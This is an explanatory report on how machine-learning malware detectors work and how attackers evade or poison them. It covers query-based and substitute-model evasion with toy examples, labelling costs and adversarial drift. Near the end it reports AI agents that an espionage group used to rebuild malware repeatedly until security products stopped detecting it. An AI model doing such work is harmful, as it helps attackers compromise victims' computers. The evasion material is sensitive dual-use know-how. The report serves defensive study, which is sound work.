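# How attackers subvert malware detectors, and what it costs to keep ground-truth labels

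## Malware detectors, their labels and their opponents

Malware is software that harms the people whose computers run it. It may steal passwords, encrypt documents and demand a ransom, or spy on the user. A malware detector is a program that scores a file and flags it as malicious when the score passes a threshold. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, which are patterns that an analyst writes after studying a particular piece of malware. Signatures are precise, but they match only malware that someone has already studied, and each one takes work to write.

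Antivirus companies therefore also use detectors that learn from examples. Developers collect a large number of files, label each one malicious or benign, and fit a statistical model that reproduces the labels. They hope the model will also be right about the great many files that nobody has examined. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, cite a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of applications were unique to a single machine.

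Learning from examples works well for photographs but is harder for malware. Malware writers study the detectors and change their files to get past them, whereas the objects in photographs don't change to avoid being recognised. Malware is also harder to label. A ground-truth label is the verdict that developers treat as correct when they train or test a detector. Almost anyone can supply one for a photograph, but establishing one for malware can take an expert many hours.

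### From file to verdict

*On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2025) divides a learned detector into a dataset of files, a feature extractor and a model. The feature extractor turns each file into a list of numbers, called features.

Static features come from the file as stored on disk. For Windows programs, the malware dataset paper *RawMal-TF* (2025) lists header values, counts of how often each byte occurs, section names and sizes, readable text such as web addresses, and imported operating-system functions. In *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) reduce each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. Some record whether any of 76 informative text patterns occurs, and 88 record errors and warnings from parsing the file.

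Dynamic features come from running the file and recording which functions it calls, which files and settings it changes, and which other machines it contacts. Analysts do this in a sandbox, usually a simulated computer that they can wipe afterwards.

Dynamic analysis takes far longer than static analysis. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues in which a model that reads the raw bytes took 0.002 seconds per file, static features of the EMBER kind took 0.09 seconds, and a dynamic run took 526 seconds. The raw-byte model was right about 90% of the time and the dynamic one about 85%, while the two together reached almost 93%. In an experiment on Linux malware that the paper also describes, dynamic features did better with two types of model and made no real difference with a third. Since neither approach is consistently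 more accurate, speed often decides the choice, and most detectors use static features.

The model turns the features into a score. In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the x's are the file's features and the w's are weights that training has set. The verdict is "malicious" when s(x) is at least some threshold t. The inputs for which s(x) equals t form the decision boundary, the dividing line between what the detector calls malicious and what it calls benign. Working detectors mostly use more flexible functions. The benchmark model of Joyce and colleagues adds up the outputs of 500 small decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and training builds each tree to correct the errors that the earlier ones left. The threshold works in the same way.

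A model trained this way can use any feature that separates the two sets of files, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. Many researchers took their benign examples from a fresh installation of Windows, and Raff and Nicholas describe how the resulting models relied on the words "Microsoft Windows" and classified everything from any other maker as malware. That was an accident of data collection, but it shows where a detector is weak. If a feature only tends to accompany malicious behaviour, an attacker can change the feature and keep the behaviour.

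### Two error rates

The detection rate (called recall in machine learning) is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Suppose that 100,000 files arrive and 5% of them are malicious. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 4,500 of the 5,000 malicious files. It also flags 475 of the 95,000 benign files, so about one alarm in ten is false.

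If only 0.5% of the files are malicious, which is closer to the share on an ordinary computer, the same detector catches 450 malicious files and raises about 498 false alarms. More than half of its alarms are then wrong, even though both error rates are the same as before.

Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more clean files, so a detection rate means little without its false positive rate. The benchmark model of Joyce and colleagues detects 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate of 1%. Virus Bulletin, a testing organisation, calls a 1% rate "prohibitively high" in its *VB100 FAQs*. Joyce and colleagues note that many detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%, at which their model would catch less malware.

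The conditions for Virus Bulletin's certificate show that the industry tolerates missed malware far more than false alarms. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product must detect at least 75% of the malicious files and may flag at most 0.05% of the clean ones, or one in 2,000. The test is probably lenient towards misses partly because it covers only static detection, while real products have further layers that may stop a file once it runs.

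False alarms must be rare because each one can do a lot of harm, and clean files so vastly outnumber malicious ones that even a small error rate produces many. AV-Comparatives, another testing laboratory, writes in *Details of False Alarms* (2026) that a single customer report can set off a great deal of engineering and support work, and that sometimes the false alarm has already made the customer lose data or put a system out of action. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, wrote in an older post on its research site, Securelist, that it checked each update of its detection database against collections of more than 120 million files before trusting it.

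Testers penalize false alarms too. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malicious files. F-Secure and TotalAV had the best protection rate, 99.98%, but each also flagged 19 clean files, so both received a lower award than Microsoft's product, which stopped 99.93% of the malware with three false alarms.

This strictness helps attackers because it forces vendors to set the threshold high, and every malicious file that scores just below it gets through. An attacker only has to make a file look no more suspicious than the oddest clean programs, which the vendor must avoid flagging.

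### What makes a file malicious

A program is malicious if it acts against its user's interests and wishes, and no single operation is enough to show this. A backup tool and ransomware may both read every document on a disk and write encrypted copies, but they differ in who holds the key and whether the user agreed.

Even a careful tester's ground truth includes some policy decisions, because people disagree about borderline cases. AV-Comparatives lists arguments vendors have made to defend flagging clean software, including that the program crashes in some circumstances, that its licence text lacks a disclosure, that it exists only in Chinese, and that other engines flag it too. The laboratory rejects most such arguments. It has also decided not to count a false alarm when a product flags "cracks" and key generators, which are tools for getting round software licences.

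Even when the definition of malware is clear, reading a file may not reveal what it does. The most common obstacle is packing, which wraps a program in a new file that holds the original in compressed or encrypted form and restores it only at run time. Anyone reading the packed file sees mostly the wrapper. Honest developers also pack their programs, to hinder copying or save space, so packing alone doesn't show that a program is malicious. Raff and Nicholas cite a large study by Aghakhani and colleagues in which learned models could still tell packed malware from packed benign software, provided that the training data fairly represented the packing tools and the tools were not too novel. Some malware instead generates part of its code while it runs, or carries an interpreter for a custom instruction set in which the harmful part is written.

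Running the file avoids much of this but creates other problems. Malware can check for signs of a simulated computer and behave harmlessly when it finds them. It may act only if a certain application is open, or wait for commands from a server that has since gone offline. Forcing the program down every path doesn't solve this, because a program with b yes-or-no branches can have up to 2ᵇ paths, which is more than a billion for 30 branches.

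Leonard Adleman proved in 1988 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it contains a virus. The proof does not rule out a detector that is right about a broad class of programs, or about nearly all the files people encounter, as long as it may fail on some others.

### Where labels come from, and what they cost

Antivirus verdicts are the labels that take the least work to collect. Each is one engine's judgment of one file at one time, and VirusTotal, an online service, collects about 70 of them for each uploaded file. Joyce and colleagues labelled their whole dataset this way. They called a file benign if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and malicious if five or more engines without known business ties did. They discarded everything in between. Other researchers combine the verdicts by different rules. No person has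 to look at the file, but the verdicts can take time to settle, and Ceschin and colleagues cite research in which this took 20 or 30 days for new threats.

Sandbox runs come next in cost. EMBER2024 contains 50,500 files for each week of collection. At the 526 seconds per file that Nguyen and colleagues measured, running one week's files would keep 44 machines busy for the whole week, whereas extracting their static features would take one machine about 76 minutes. The sandbox produces only a log of behaviour, so a person or a rule still has to decide whether that behaviour is malicious.

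Labelling by expert analysis takes by far the most time. Raff and Nicholas cite a 2013 figure of around ten hours for an expert to characterise one malicious program, and a later study whose participants reported anything from hours to weeks. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 professional analysts at 18 companies, most of whom analysed between 5 and 20 samples a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows at most two to eight hours per sample.

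Half of EMBER2024's weekly files, 25,250, are malicious. Analyzing them at ten hours each would occupy more than 6,000 full-time analysts. This overstates the work needed to label them, because the ten hours produce an account of what the program does, and deciding only whether it is malicious can take much less time. But even at one hour per file, the work would need over 600 analysts, and the sample is only part of what appears in a week.

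*What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) surveyed another 21 professionals in early 2023. None had a fully automated process, and 48% worked mostly by hand. On average, they struggled with unpacking in 32% of cases, and in 45% of cases with finding the conditions that trigger the malicious behaviour. One wrote, "I like automation, but I don't trust it. I recheck everything." The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents, but malware authors create these difficulties on purpose.

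Defenders therefore have a labelling budget, the number of files that experts or costly analysis can label in a given period. They depend on antivirus verdicts for nearly all other files, so new detectors learn largely from the output of existing ones.

### What attackers want and what they know

Attackers have two main ways to make a detector fail, evasion and poisoning. In evasion, they change a malicious file so that a trained detector classifies it as benign. In poisoning, they place files or labels in the training data so that the next detector makes errors, either specific errors the attacker chose or errors in general.

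Sorting the literature by goal, He and colleagues found that most published attacks aim to make detectors miss malware. Attackers may also want false positives, because customers will switch off or replace a detector that flags their ordinary software. Vendors have little tolerance for such errors, so false positives may do more damage than missed malware. A third goal, stealing the model or its training data, has been studied much less.

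An attacker's method depends on what they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the features, and the model, including its weights, and can compute which changes to a file would lower its score. A grey-box attacker knows only some of this, such as the features but not the weights. A black-box attacker knows none of it and can only submit files and observe the resulting verdicts or scores.

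Real attackers are usually closer to the black-box end, and He and colleagues list strong assumptions about attackers' knowledge among the reasons published attacks are impractical. Black-box access still helps attackers considerably, because vendors sell their products to anyone and a malware author can test a file before releasing it. Vendors respond by keeping some of the detection on their own servers, which according to AV-Comparatives prevents malware authors from adapting quickly to new rules. Detection also depends partly on these servers. In AV-Comparatives' March 2026 test, scans detected an average of 91.2% of the malicious files offline and 96.8% online.

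Joyce and colleagues tested their model on 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first but at least five flagged later. They mixed these with the 303,000 benign files of their test set and measured how well the model's scores ranked the malicious files above the benign ones, with 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.57, against 0.997 on the ordinary test set. The comparison is not quite fair, because this measure falls when malicious files are rare, and half of the ordinary test set is malicious. Another of their tests gives a better comparison. It used the same benign files and 2,709 malicious ones from families (groups of related malware) that were absent from the training data. The model scored 0.90 on that test, even though malicious files were rarer still. Novelty hurt the model, but the loss was much larger on files that had evaded other detectors.

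### The retraining cycle

A vendor trains a detector on labelled files and releases it. Some attackers find that the detector now blocks their files, and they change the files until it misses them. The vendor learns of the new files from customers, other companies or its own monitoring, and has to find out which are malicious. Analysts and automatic systems label as many as they can. The vendor adds the confirmed malware to the training data. It then either retrains the detector at intervals or, as He and colleagues describe, updates it continuously, and attackers change their files again in response.

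The old training data becomes less useful with each round, because it describes files that attackers have stopped making. This is one cause of concept drift, a change over time in the files or in what their features indicate. Detectors therefore always need new labels, and Ceschin and colleagues call the analyst who supplies them a bottleneck in the learning process. The cycle also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data, since they wrote much of what a vendor collects for retraining.

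An attacker who tests a file against a detector learns the result almost at once, but the defender may need weeks to get a reliable label. One analyst whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed put the life of a piece of malware at "oftentimes hours, or at most days". Many files have stopped circulating by the time their labels arrive. Those labels can still help the next detector recognise newer malware, to the extent that it resembles the older files.

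## How attackers alter files and probe detectors

To evade a detector, an attacker has to bring a malicious file's score below the threshold without breaking the program. Many different changes can usually do this, but some take more work or do more damage to the program than others. Researchers therefore treat evasion as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find a change that works with the least effort or damage.

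### The cheapest change

Let z be the original file, z′ the altered file, and φ the feature extractor. The attacker's problem is to

choose z′ to minimise c(z, z′), subject to s(φ(z′)) < t and z′ still doing what z did,

where s is the detector's score and t its threshold. The cost c covers whatever the attacker would rather avoid, such as programming work, computing time, or a program that does its job less well.

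Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a file's features and flags the file if the total exceeds 1.0. One feature has a weight of 2.0, another has a weight of 1.5, and several benign-looking features have a weight of −1.0 each. A malicious file with the first two features and none of the others scores 3.5. Adding two benign-looking features lowers the score to 1.5, still above the threshold. Adding a third lowers it to 0.5, and the file gets through. The attacker has removed nothing, so the program can still do everything it did before.

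Removing a feature would take fewer changes. Without the feature of weight 2.0, the file would score 1.5, and adding one feature would lower the score to 0.5. But the removed feature may come from the function that makes the malware useful to its author, who would then lose too much by removing it. He et al. note that current attacks based on repeated queries only insert dummy benign features and leave the malicious ones intact. They think attackers could make evasion easier by redesigning the malicious part as well.

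The threshold also affects the price. If the vendor raised it to 3.0 to spare more clean programs, one addition would be enough.

The idea comes from research on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, and getting the message through brings a gain, so altering a message is worthwhile only if the lowest total cost of getting it past the filter is less than the gain. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple statistical model that adds up the evidence from each word, much like the weighted sum above. When costs and weights differ from word to word, finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, though good approximations are fast. When every added word has the same cost, the spammer can add words in order of how much they lower the score.

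Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message but remove none, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408. A second filter, designed to anticipate the added words, missed only 93, but its designers had given it the spammer's costs and strategy.

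They also let the two sides keep reacting to each other, and the game never settled. The innocent words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent. The spammer then switched to other words. Once the first set had disappeared from spam, the filter treated it as innocent again, and the spammer could reuse it.

### From numbers to a working program

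A spam message is still readable with 20 stray words added, but adding 20 stray pieces to a program may stop it from running. Researchers distinguish between the feature space, which contains the numbers that a detector computes, and the problem space, which contains the real files. With images the two are almost the same, since an attacker can set each pixel to any value. A feature extractor for software discards most of the file, so many different programs produce the same numbers. Some combinations of numbers also match no working program. An attacker therefore has no general way to turn a desired list of features back into a file.

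Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints that a real attack has to satisfy:

- The attacker needs transformations that can make the change automatically. Often it is possible to add code but not to remove it.
- The altered program has to keep the behaviour that matters. No method can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means running both through a set of tests.
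- The result has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change has to survive preprocessing that involves no machine learning, such as a tool that strips out code that never runs.

Several earlier attacks fail to meet one or more of these requirements. In one, the attacker adds entries to the manifest, the file that lists the permissions an Android app requests. This doesn't affect what the app does, but a defender can find and ignore permissions that the code never uses. Another may change the program's behaviour considerably, which Pierazzi and colleagues suggest could explain why so many of the altered apps failed.

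Even a permissible change rarely has exactly the intended effect on the features. To add a working call to some function, the attacker also has to add valid inputs for it and any other code it depends on, which adds more features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the original features are x and the intended change is δ, the finished file has features x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. In the example above, suppose the three benign-looking additions also add a side-effect feature with a weight of 0.7. The score is then 1.2 instead of 0.5, and the detector still flags the file. Side effects can also lower the score, but the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance and has to build the file and test it.

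They also prove two results about when attacks exist. A working evasive file can exist only if some permitted change to the feature numbers would evade the detector. Such a change guarantees that a working evasive file exists only if the attacker can turn every permitted change into a working file, which is roughly true of images and generally false of software. So a proof that no permitted change can succeed would also rule out real attacks, as long as the permitted changes cover everything attackers can really do. A successful attack on the numbers shows only that a real attack might exist.

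*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that evaded several learned detectors 98% to 100% of the time. The attack produced only lists of feature values, and its designers proposed no way to turn them back into programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues did produce working files, by automatically copying functioning code from benign apps into malicious ones. Their dataset contained 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. They evaded DREBIN, a well-known detector that uses a weighted sum of an app's features, and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Altering each app took a few minutes on average. They assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the detector and tried to evade only static analysis. They found that the problem-space constraints make evasion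 harder but don't prevent it.

### Full knowledge and substitute models

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights. If the model is a weighted sum, the attacker can sort the possible additions by how much they lower the score and apply the most effective first. With a more flexible model, the attacker can often compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change in the features would lower the score fastest. Some detectors have no useful gradient. For example, the score of a model made of decision trees, like the benchmark model of Joyce and colleagues, changes in jumps, so even an attacker who knows everything about the model has to search in some other way. The feature extractor is also an obstacle, because a gradient over the features doesn't show how to edit the file.

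An attacker who can't see inside the detector may train a substitute, a separate model meant to behave like the detector. The training data can be a public collection of labelled files or files labelled with the detector's own outputs. The attacker finds a change that fools the substitute and hopes it also fools the detector. This often works, since models trained on similar files tend to rely on similar features.

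The attack can also fail by a small margin. Suppose the substitute has learned weights of 1.9 and 1.5 for the two suspicious features and −1.3 for each benign-looking one, and has the same threshold of 1.0 as the real detector. It gives the malicious file a score of 3.4, and two additions lower that to 0.8. The real detector gives the same altered file 1.5 and flags it. Attackers can allow for such differences by changing more than the substitute requires, but the extra work may be unnecessary.

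It is still unclear how well a substitute's scores predict the target's behaviour. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that an attack that learns a policy for choosing changes outperformed earlier attacks. One conclusion is that relying on a substitute's confidence scores weakens black-box attacks. A substitute may agree with the target on most verdicts but rank the possible changes differently, and an attacker needs the ranking to choose between them.

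### Learning from the detector's answers

Attackers can instead test altered files on the target itself. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out how much an attacker can learn this way from verdicts alone. They considered it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter completely, as Dalvi and colleagues had. Their attacker starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through, and can then submit others but see only whether the filter blocks them.

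The attacker starts with a message that the filter lets through and makes it more like the desired spam message one step at a time, keeping each step only if the filter still lets the result through. Each step either undoes one difference between the two messages or replaces two differences with one. Lowd and Meek proved that if the filter adds up the weights of the features present in a message, and every change counts equally, the final message differs from the desired spam in at most twice as many features as necessary. The attacker never learns the weights. The attack also doesn't depend on knowing whether a particular feature can ever affect the verdict. Determining that is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

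They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Its cost was within 17% of the minimum more than half the time and 50% above the minimum in the worst case. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on which words the attacker tried, and the longest run needed about 6.5 million. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not start because the attacker found no single change that altered the verdict.

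Attackers can save queries by accepting a worse result. Against the naive Bayes filter, limiting the attacker to the 1,000 most common English words instead of a 23,000-word dictionary cut the median number of queries from 261,000 to 25,000, but raised the median number of changed words from 23 to 34. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and wrote that someone who knew the domain could use far fewer queries.

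A detector that returns its score gives an attacker more information than one that returns only a verdict. In the first example, the score falls from 3.5 to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 as the attacker adds features, so the attacker can see that each addition helps. With only verdicts, the attacker would see "malicious" three times and then "benign", and would learn nothing from the first two additions.

Many possible changes to a file don't affect the detector's score. *More Is Never Less* (2026) compares attackers with different amounts of knowledge, including one who draws additions at random and keeps them only if the score drops. In its experiments, a median of 67% of the 7,694 available additions left the score unchanged. The paper is about making detectors resistant to additions, so the share may be lower for ordinary detectors.

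Suppose one addition in three lowers the score by 1.0 and the others do nothing. An attacker who sees scores needs nine queries on average to find three useful additions, and can discard the useless ones as they appear. An attacker who sees only verdicts can keep every addition until the verdict changes. That also takes nine queries on average, but leaves about six useless additions in the file. Removing the earlier additions one by one to find the useless ones takes about eight more queries. Hiding the score therefore roughly doubles the attacker's work here, a modest gain for the defender. Hiding it helps more if some additions raise the score through side effects. An attacker who sees scores can drop those at once, but one who sees only verdicts may keep adding harmful changes and never get below the threshold.

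### Limits on queries

Vendors can make querying harder by capping the number of files a customer may submit, charging for each one, or delaying the answer. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), which deals with classifiers in general, includes such a cap in its definition of a score-based attack, so the attack fails if the attacker uses up the permitted queries before the input crosses the decision boundary. A cap of a few hundred queries would have stopped a typical run of Lowd and Meek's attack long before it finished.

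Newer attacks work within much tighter query limits. *REPLICANT* got 78.8% of malware past detectors within twenty queries, across 1,764 experimental settings. Part of that success came from outdated detectors, since the main tests used malware from the year after the detector's training period. On malware from the same year as the training data, the attack still succeeded 70.0% of the time on average.

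A vendor can also look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives, because an attacker typically submits a series of nearly identical inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. On average, its system recognised an attack within 20 queries on one set of images and within 45 on another. If those figures carried over to malware, that would be too late to stop many attacks that use as few queries as REPLICANT's. The paper also reports that an earlier system, Blacklight, could not tell harmless series of similar images from attacks. A software developer who checks every new build of a legitimate program would produce the same kind of series.

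These measures also protect only the part of a detector that runs on the vendor's servers, because a vendor can't count the tests that someone runs against the part installed on customers' machines. The main limit on those tests is computing time, which can be considerable. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports on an attack that uses only the detector's score. The detector ran locally and the attack used 30 parallel processes, but it was still slow enough that the paper describes a much larger search as impractical for a real attacker.

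### What real attackers do

Research detectors are easier targets than commercial products. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* also describes an attack in which a program learned by trial and error which changes to make. It evaded two research detectors at rates of 74.4% and 97.7%, and commercial antivirus products at a rate of 48.3%, which would still be very useful to a criminal. Commercial products usually combine several kinds of detection, so fooling one model may not be enough.

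Whether criminals use such methods is less clear. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that criminals mostly use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against more elaborate attacks. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from gradient computations or from inputs optimised to fool a model.

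Apruzzese and colleagues also examined phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. A security company gave them about 9,000 pages from July 2022 that its learned detector had been uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers then looked at a small subset of the remaining pages and found tricks that people had known for decades.

This evidence has a gap because the company supplied pages near the decision boundary. A well-optimised attack might lower a page's score so far that the detector confidently passes it, and such a page would not have been in the sample. Phishing pages are also much easier to alter than programs. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

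Later work has not supplied the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It calls simple changes made without any knowledge of the model the most practical attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented, supposedly real-world cases. In some of them, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to mount such an attack in practice.

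An attacker can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection that real attackers don't use them. It assumes that an attacker would follow much the same strategy by trial and error, picking candidate changes at random and keeping the best. This is still a search for a low-effort change that works, but it needs more attempts, so limits on queries matter more.

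People with experience may not need many attempts either. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. But the winning team was the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Apruzzese and colleagues take this as evidence that the number of queries is a poor measure of effort, because it leaves out the time people spend thinking. They found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of these papers gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

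They also describe Facebook's spam detection system, in which learned models are only one component. Its first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and the system doesn't return its verdict immediately. An attacker has to get past every layer and may not find out which one stopped the attempt. Most published attacks target a single model that answers at once, so they probably look more effective than they would be in use.

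Malware authors test their work, and some early versions turn up on public scanning services such as VirusTotal. FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* relays a finding by Google's threat intelligence group about HONESTCUE, malware discovered in September 2025 that uses a language model to write part of its code. A single submitter had uploaded successive versions to VirusTotal, which suggested that one person or a small group was still experimenting. This is weak evidence of evasion testing, because the uploads alone don't show why the submitter made them. Testing in public also has a drawback for criminals, because VirusTotal shares uploaded files with security companies.

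### Malware that AI writes and rewrites

AI can reduce the human effort that query counts don't measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 67.3% had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary of the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The figure covers only users Anthropic had caught, so it can't show how much of all malware involves AI or how well the resulting programs avoid detection.

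Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) looked for such programs on real computers. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious samples with some connection to AI, ranging from programs that call a language model while they run to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the filename. Only 12 had appeared on customers' computers running the company's endpoint software, which raised an alert for all 12. About 97% of the samples existed only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal. Many were researchers' demonstrations or came from organisations testing their own defences.

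The count is weaker evidence about late 2026 than its date suggests. The data from customers' computers cover only one company's customers, from December 2024 to June 2025. Unit 42 searched for exact files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints that change whenever any part of a file changes, so the search would have missed a rebuilt version of a known sample. That is a serious limitation in a study of malware whose authors can rebuild it quickly. The count also leaves out any malware that nobody had yet connected with AI.

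The 12 samples do include one case of fast rebuilding. Seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers believe its author partly wrote with a language model. The author compiled all seven within six days in January 2025. Unit 42 thinks this pace suggests help from AI, although a programmer could also do this without AI. Palo Alto Networks' software raised an alert for every version that ran. Changing the code did not help the author much, because the program kept doing the same suspicious things, such as disabling Windows' built-in antivirus and deleting backup copies.

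Another of the 12 posed as a recipe application and carried a valid digital signature, which identifies a program's publisher. The signature initially suppressed static detection. The security software stopped the program because few other programs in the affected organisations came from that publisher and because its contents looked packed. A sandbox run then confirmed the verdict.

Arctic Wolf, another security company, found that signature-based antivirus engines detected nothing in 39% of AI-assisted samples at the time of collection. That figure covers signatures alone, while Unit 42's perfect record counts alerts from a product that also observes behaviour, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the AI-assisted malware to known targeted attacks, so it too found few signs of serious use.

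Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a later case. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, among others. The group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, and the group had designed them to repeat this until no product detected it. The group then prepared the new version for use against its targets.

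This search is guided by detectors' responses and needs no gradients or substitute model. Programmers have done the same by hand for decades. Here the agents did the rewriting, and people mainly refined the agents' instructions. Automation saves much of the time that such a group's programmers used to spend responding to each new detection.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them. The qualification is reasonable because Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took or how often it succeeded. Anthropic can observe what people do with its models, but it sees much less of what happens on victims' computers. Its warning is also mainly about static detection. A rebuilt program that behaves as before may still set off the behavioural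 alerts that caught FunkSec.

Besides rebuilding its malware, the group made some of it block security updates on the victim's computer, so that new signatures would never arrive. Once malware is running, this can take less effort than changing the file each time a vendor learns to recognise it.

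## How evasion shifts the data, and how the shift is detected

When attackers change their files to evade a detector, they also change the data the next detector will learn from. This is adversarial drift, the part of concept drift caused by attackers reacting to detection. Ordinary software also changes, for instance when a new version of Android replaces old functions, and both kinds of change make detectors less accurate. The difference matters to vendors because each new detector causes more adversarial drift, while ordinary change continues whatever they do.

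### Data that depend on the detector

Number the months k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let pₖ(x, y) be the probability that a file arriving in month k has features x and correct label y. This probability is a product of two parts:

pₖ(x, y) = pₖ(x) · pₖ(y | x).

Data can shift in how common a feature pattern is, or in how likely a file with that pattern is to be malicious or benign. Following earlier work, *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) calls the first change virtual drift when it happens alone, and the second real drift. The two changes often happen together.

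Real drift is a change in how reliably a feature pattern indicates that a file is malicious or benign. It can happen without any file changing its label, because many different programs can share one pattern. If malware authors copy the features of some group of benign programs, a pattern that used to indicate a harmless file no longer does. Evasion therefore tends to cause real drift, which leaves the old decision boundary in the wrong place.

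With adversaries, the detector is itself one of the causes of next month's data:

pₖ₊₁ = G(pₖ, fₖ, eₖ).

Here fₖ is the detector in use in month k, and eₖ stands for everything else that changes, such as programming tools, operating systems and criminal business models. The function G includes the attackers' search for the easiest change that gets a file past fₖ. A vendor can test fₖ only on files that already exist, but its customers will face files from pₖ₊₁, which depends on the detector the vendor releases. Even a careful test on past files therefore can't measure how well a detector will do against the files attackers create in response to it.

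### Retraining in a small example

Suppose 10,000 files arrive each month, of which 100 are malicious. All the malicious files have a suspicious feature M that the attackers need. The attackers can add either of two harmless features, A and B. Each month, 10 benign files have M alone, 40 have M with A, and 40 have M with B. The mix of benign files never changes. The vendor gets correct labels immediately and flags a pattern if more than half of last month's files with that pattern were malicious.

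In month 1, all the malware has M alone. Of the 110 files with that pattern, 91% are malicious, so the vendor flags it. In month 2, the attackers add A, and the detector misses all 100 malicious files and flags only the 10 benign files with M alone. The malicious share of files with both M and A rises from 0% in month 1 to 71% (100 of 140) in month 2, which is real drift.

The vendor retrains on data from month 2 and starts flagging M with A. It also stops flagging M alone, because all ten files with that pattern in month 2 were benign. In month 3 the attackers take A out again, and the detector misses all the malware again and raises 40 false alarms. The two sides can repeat this indefinitely, much as the spammer and the filter did in the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues.

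Keeping the old data prevents this particular cycle but slows the response to new evasions. After two months, M alone is 83% malicious in the combined data and M with A is 56% malicious, so the vendor flags both. The attackers then switch to B. At the end of month 3, the combined data contain 100 malicious files with M and B but 120 benign ones, so the vendor doesn't flag the pattern and the attackers can use it for another month. M with A has also fallen back below half.

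The vendor could stop the evasion by flagging every file with M, but this would cause 90 false alarms a month among 9,900 benign files. That rate, 0.9%, is far higher than vendors usually tolerate.

### Formal accounts

*Approaches to Adversarial Drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013) applied this kind of reasoning to malware detection. According to Baqazi's slides on the paper, it defines adversarial drift as changes designed to evade the classifier immediately or to make future evasion easier. The second part of the definition matters because an attacker may accept detection today to influence the next round of training.

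They proposed training a separate classifier for each malware family and combining the results. They called the benefit isolation, meaning that if attackers manipulate the files of one family, the classifiers for other families should be largely unaffected. They also wanted detectors to be responsive, so that when an operator corrects the verdict on an important file, the system gets that file right from then on. Machine learning researchers usually distrust perfect accuracy on training data, because it can come with poor accuracy on new files, so they proposed putting lists of known bad and known good files around the learned model. Such lists are reliable for the files on them, but exact matching would not help detect a rebuilt version of the same malware.

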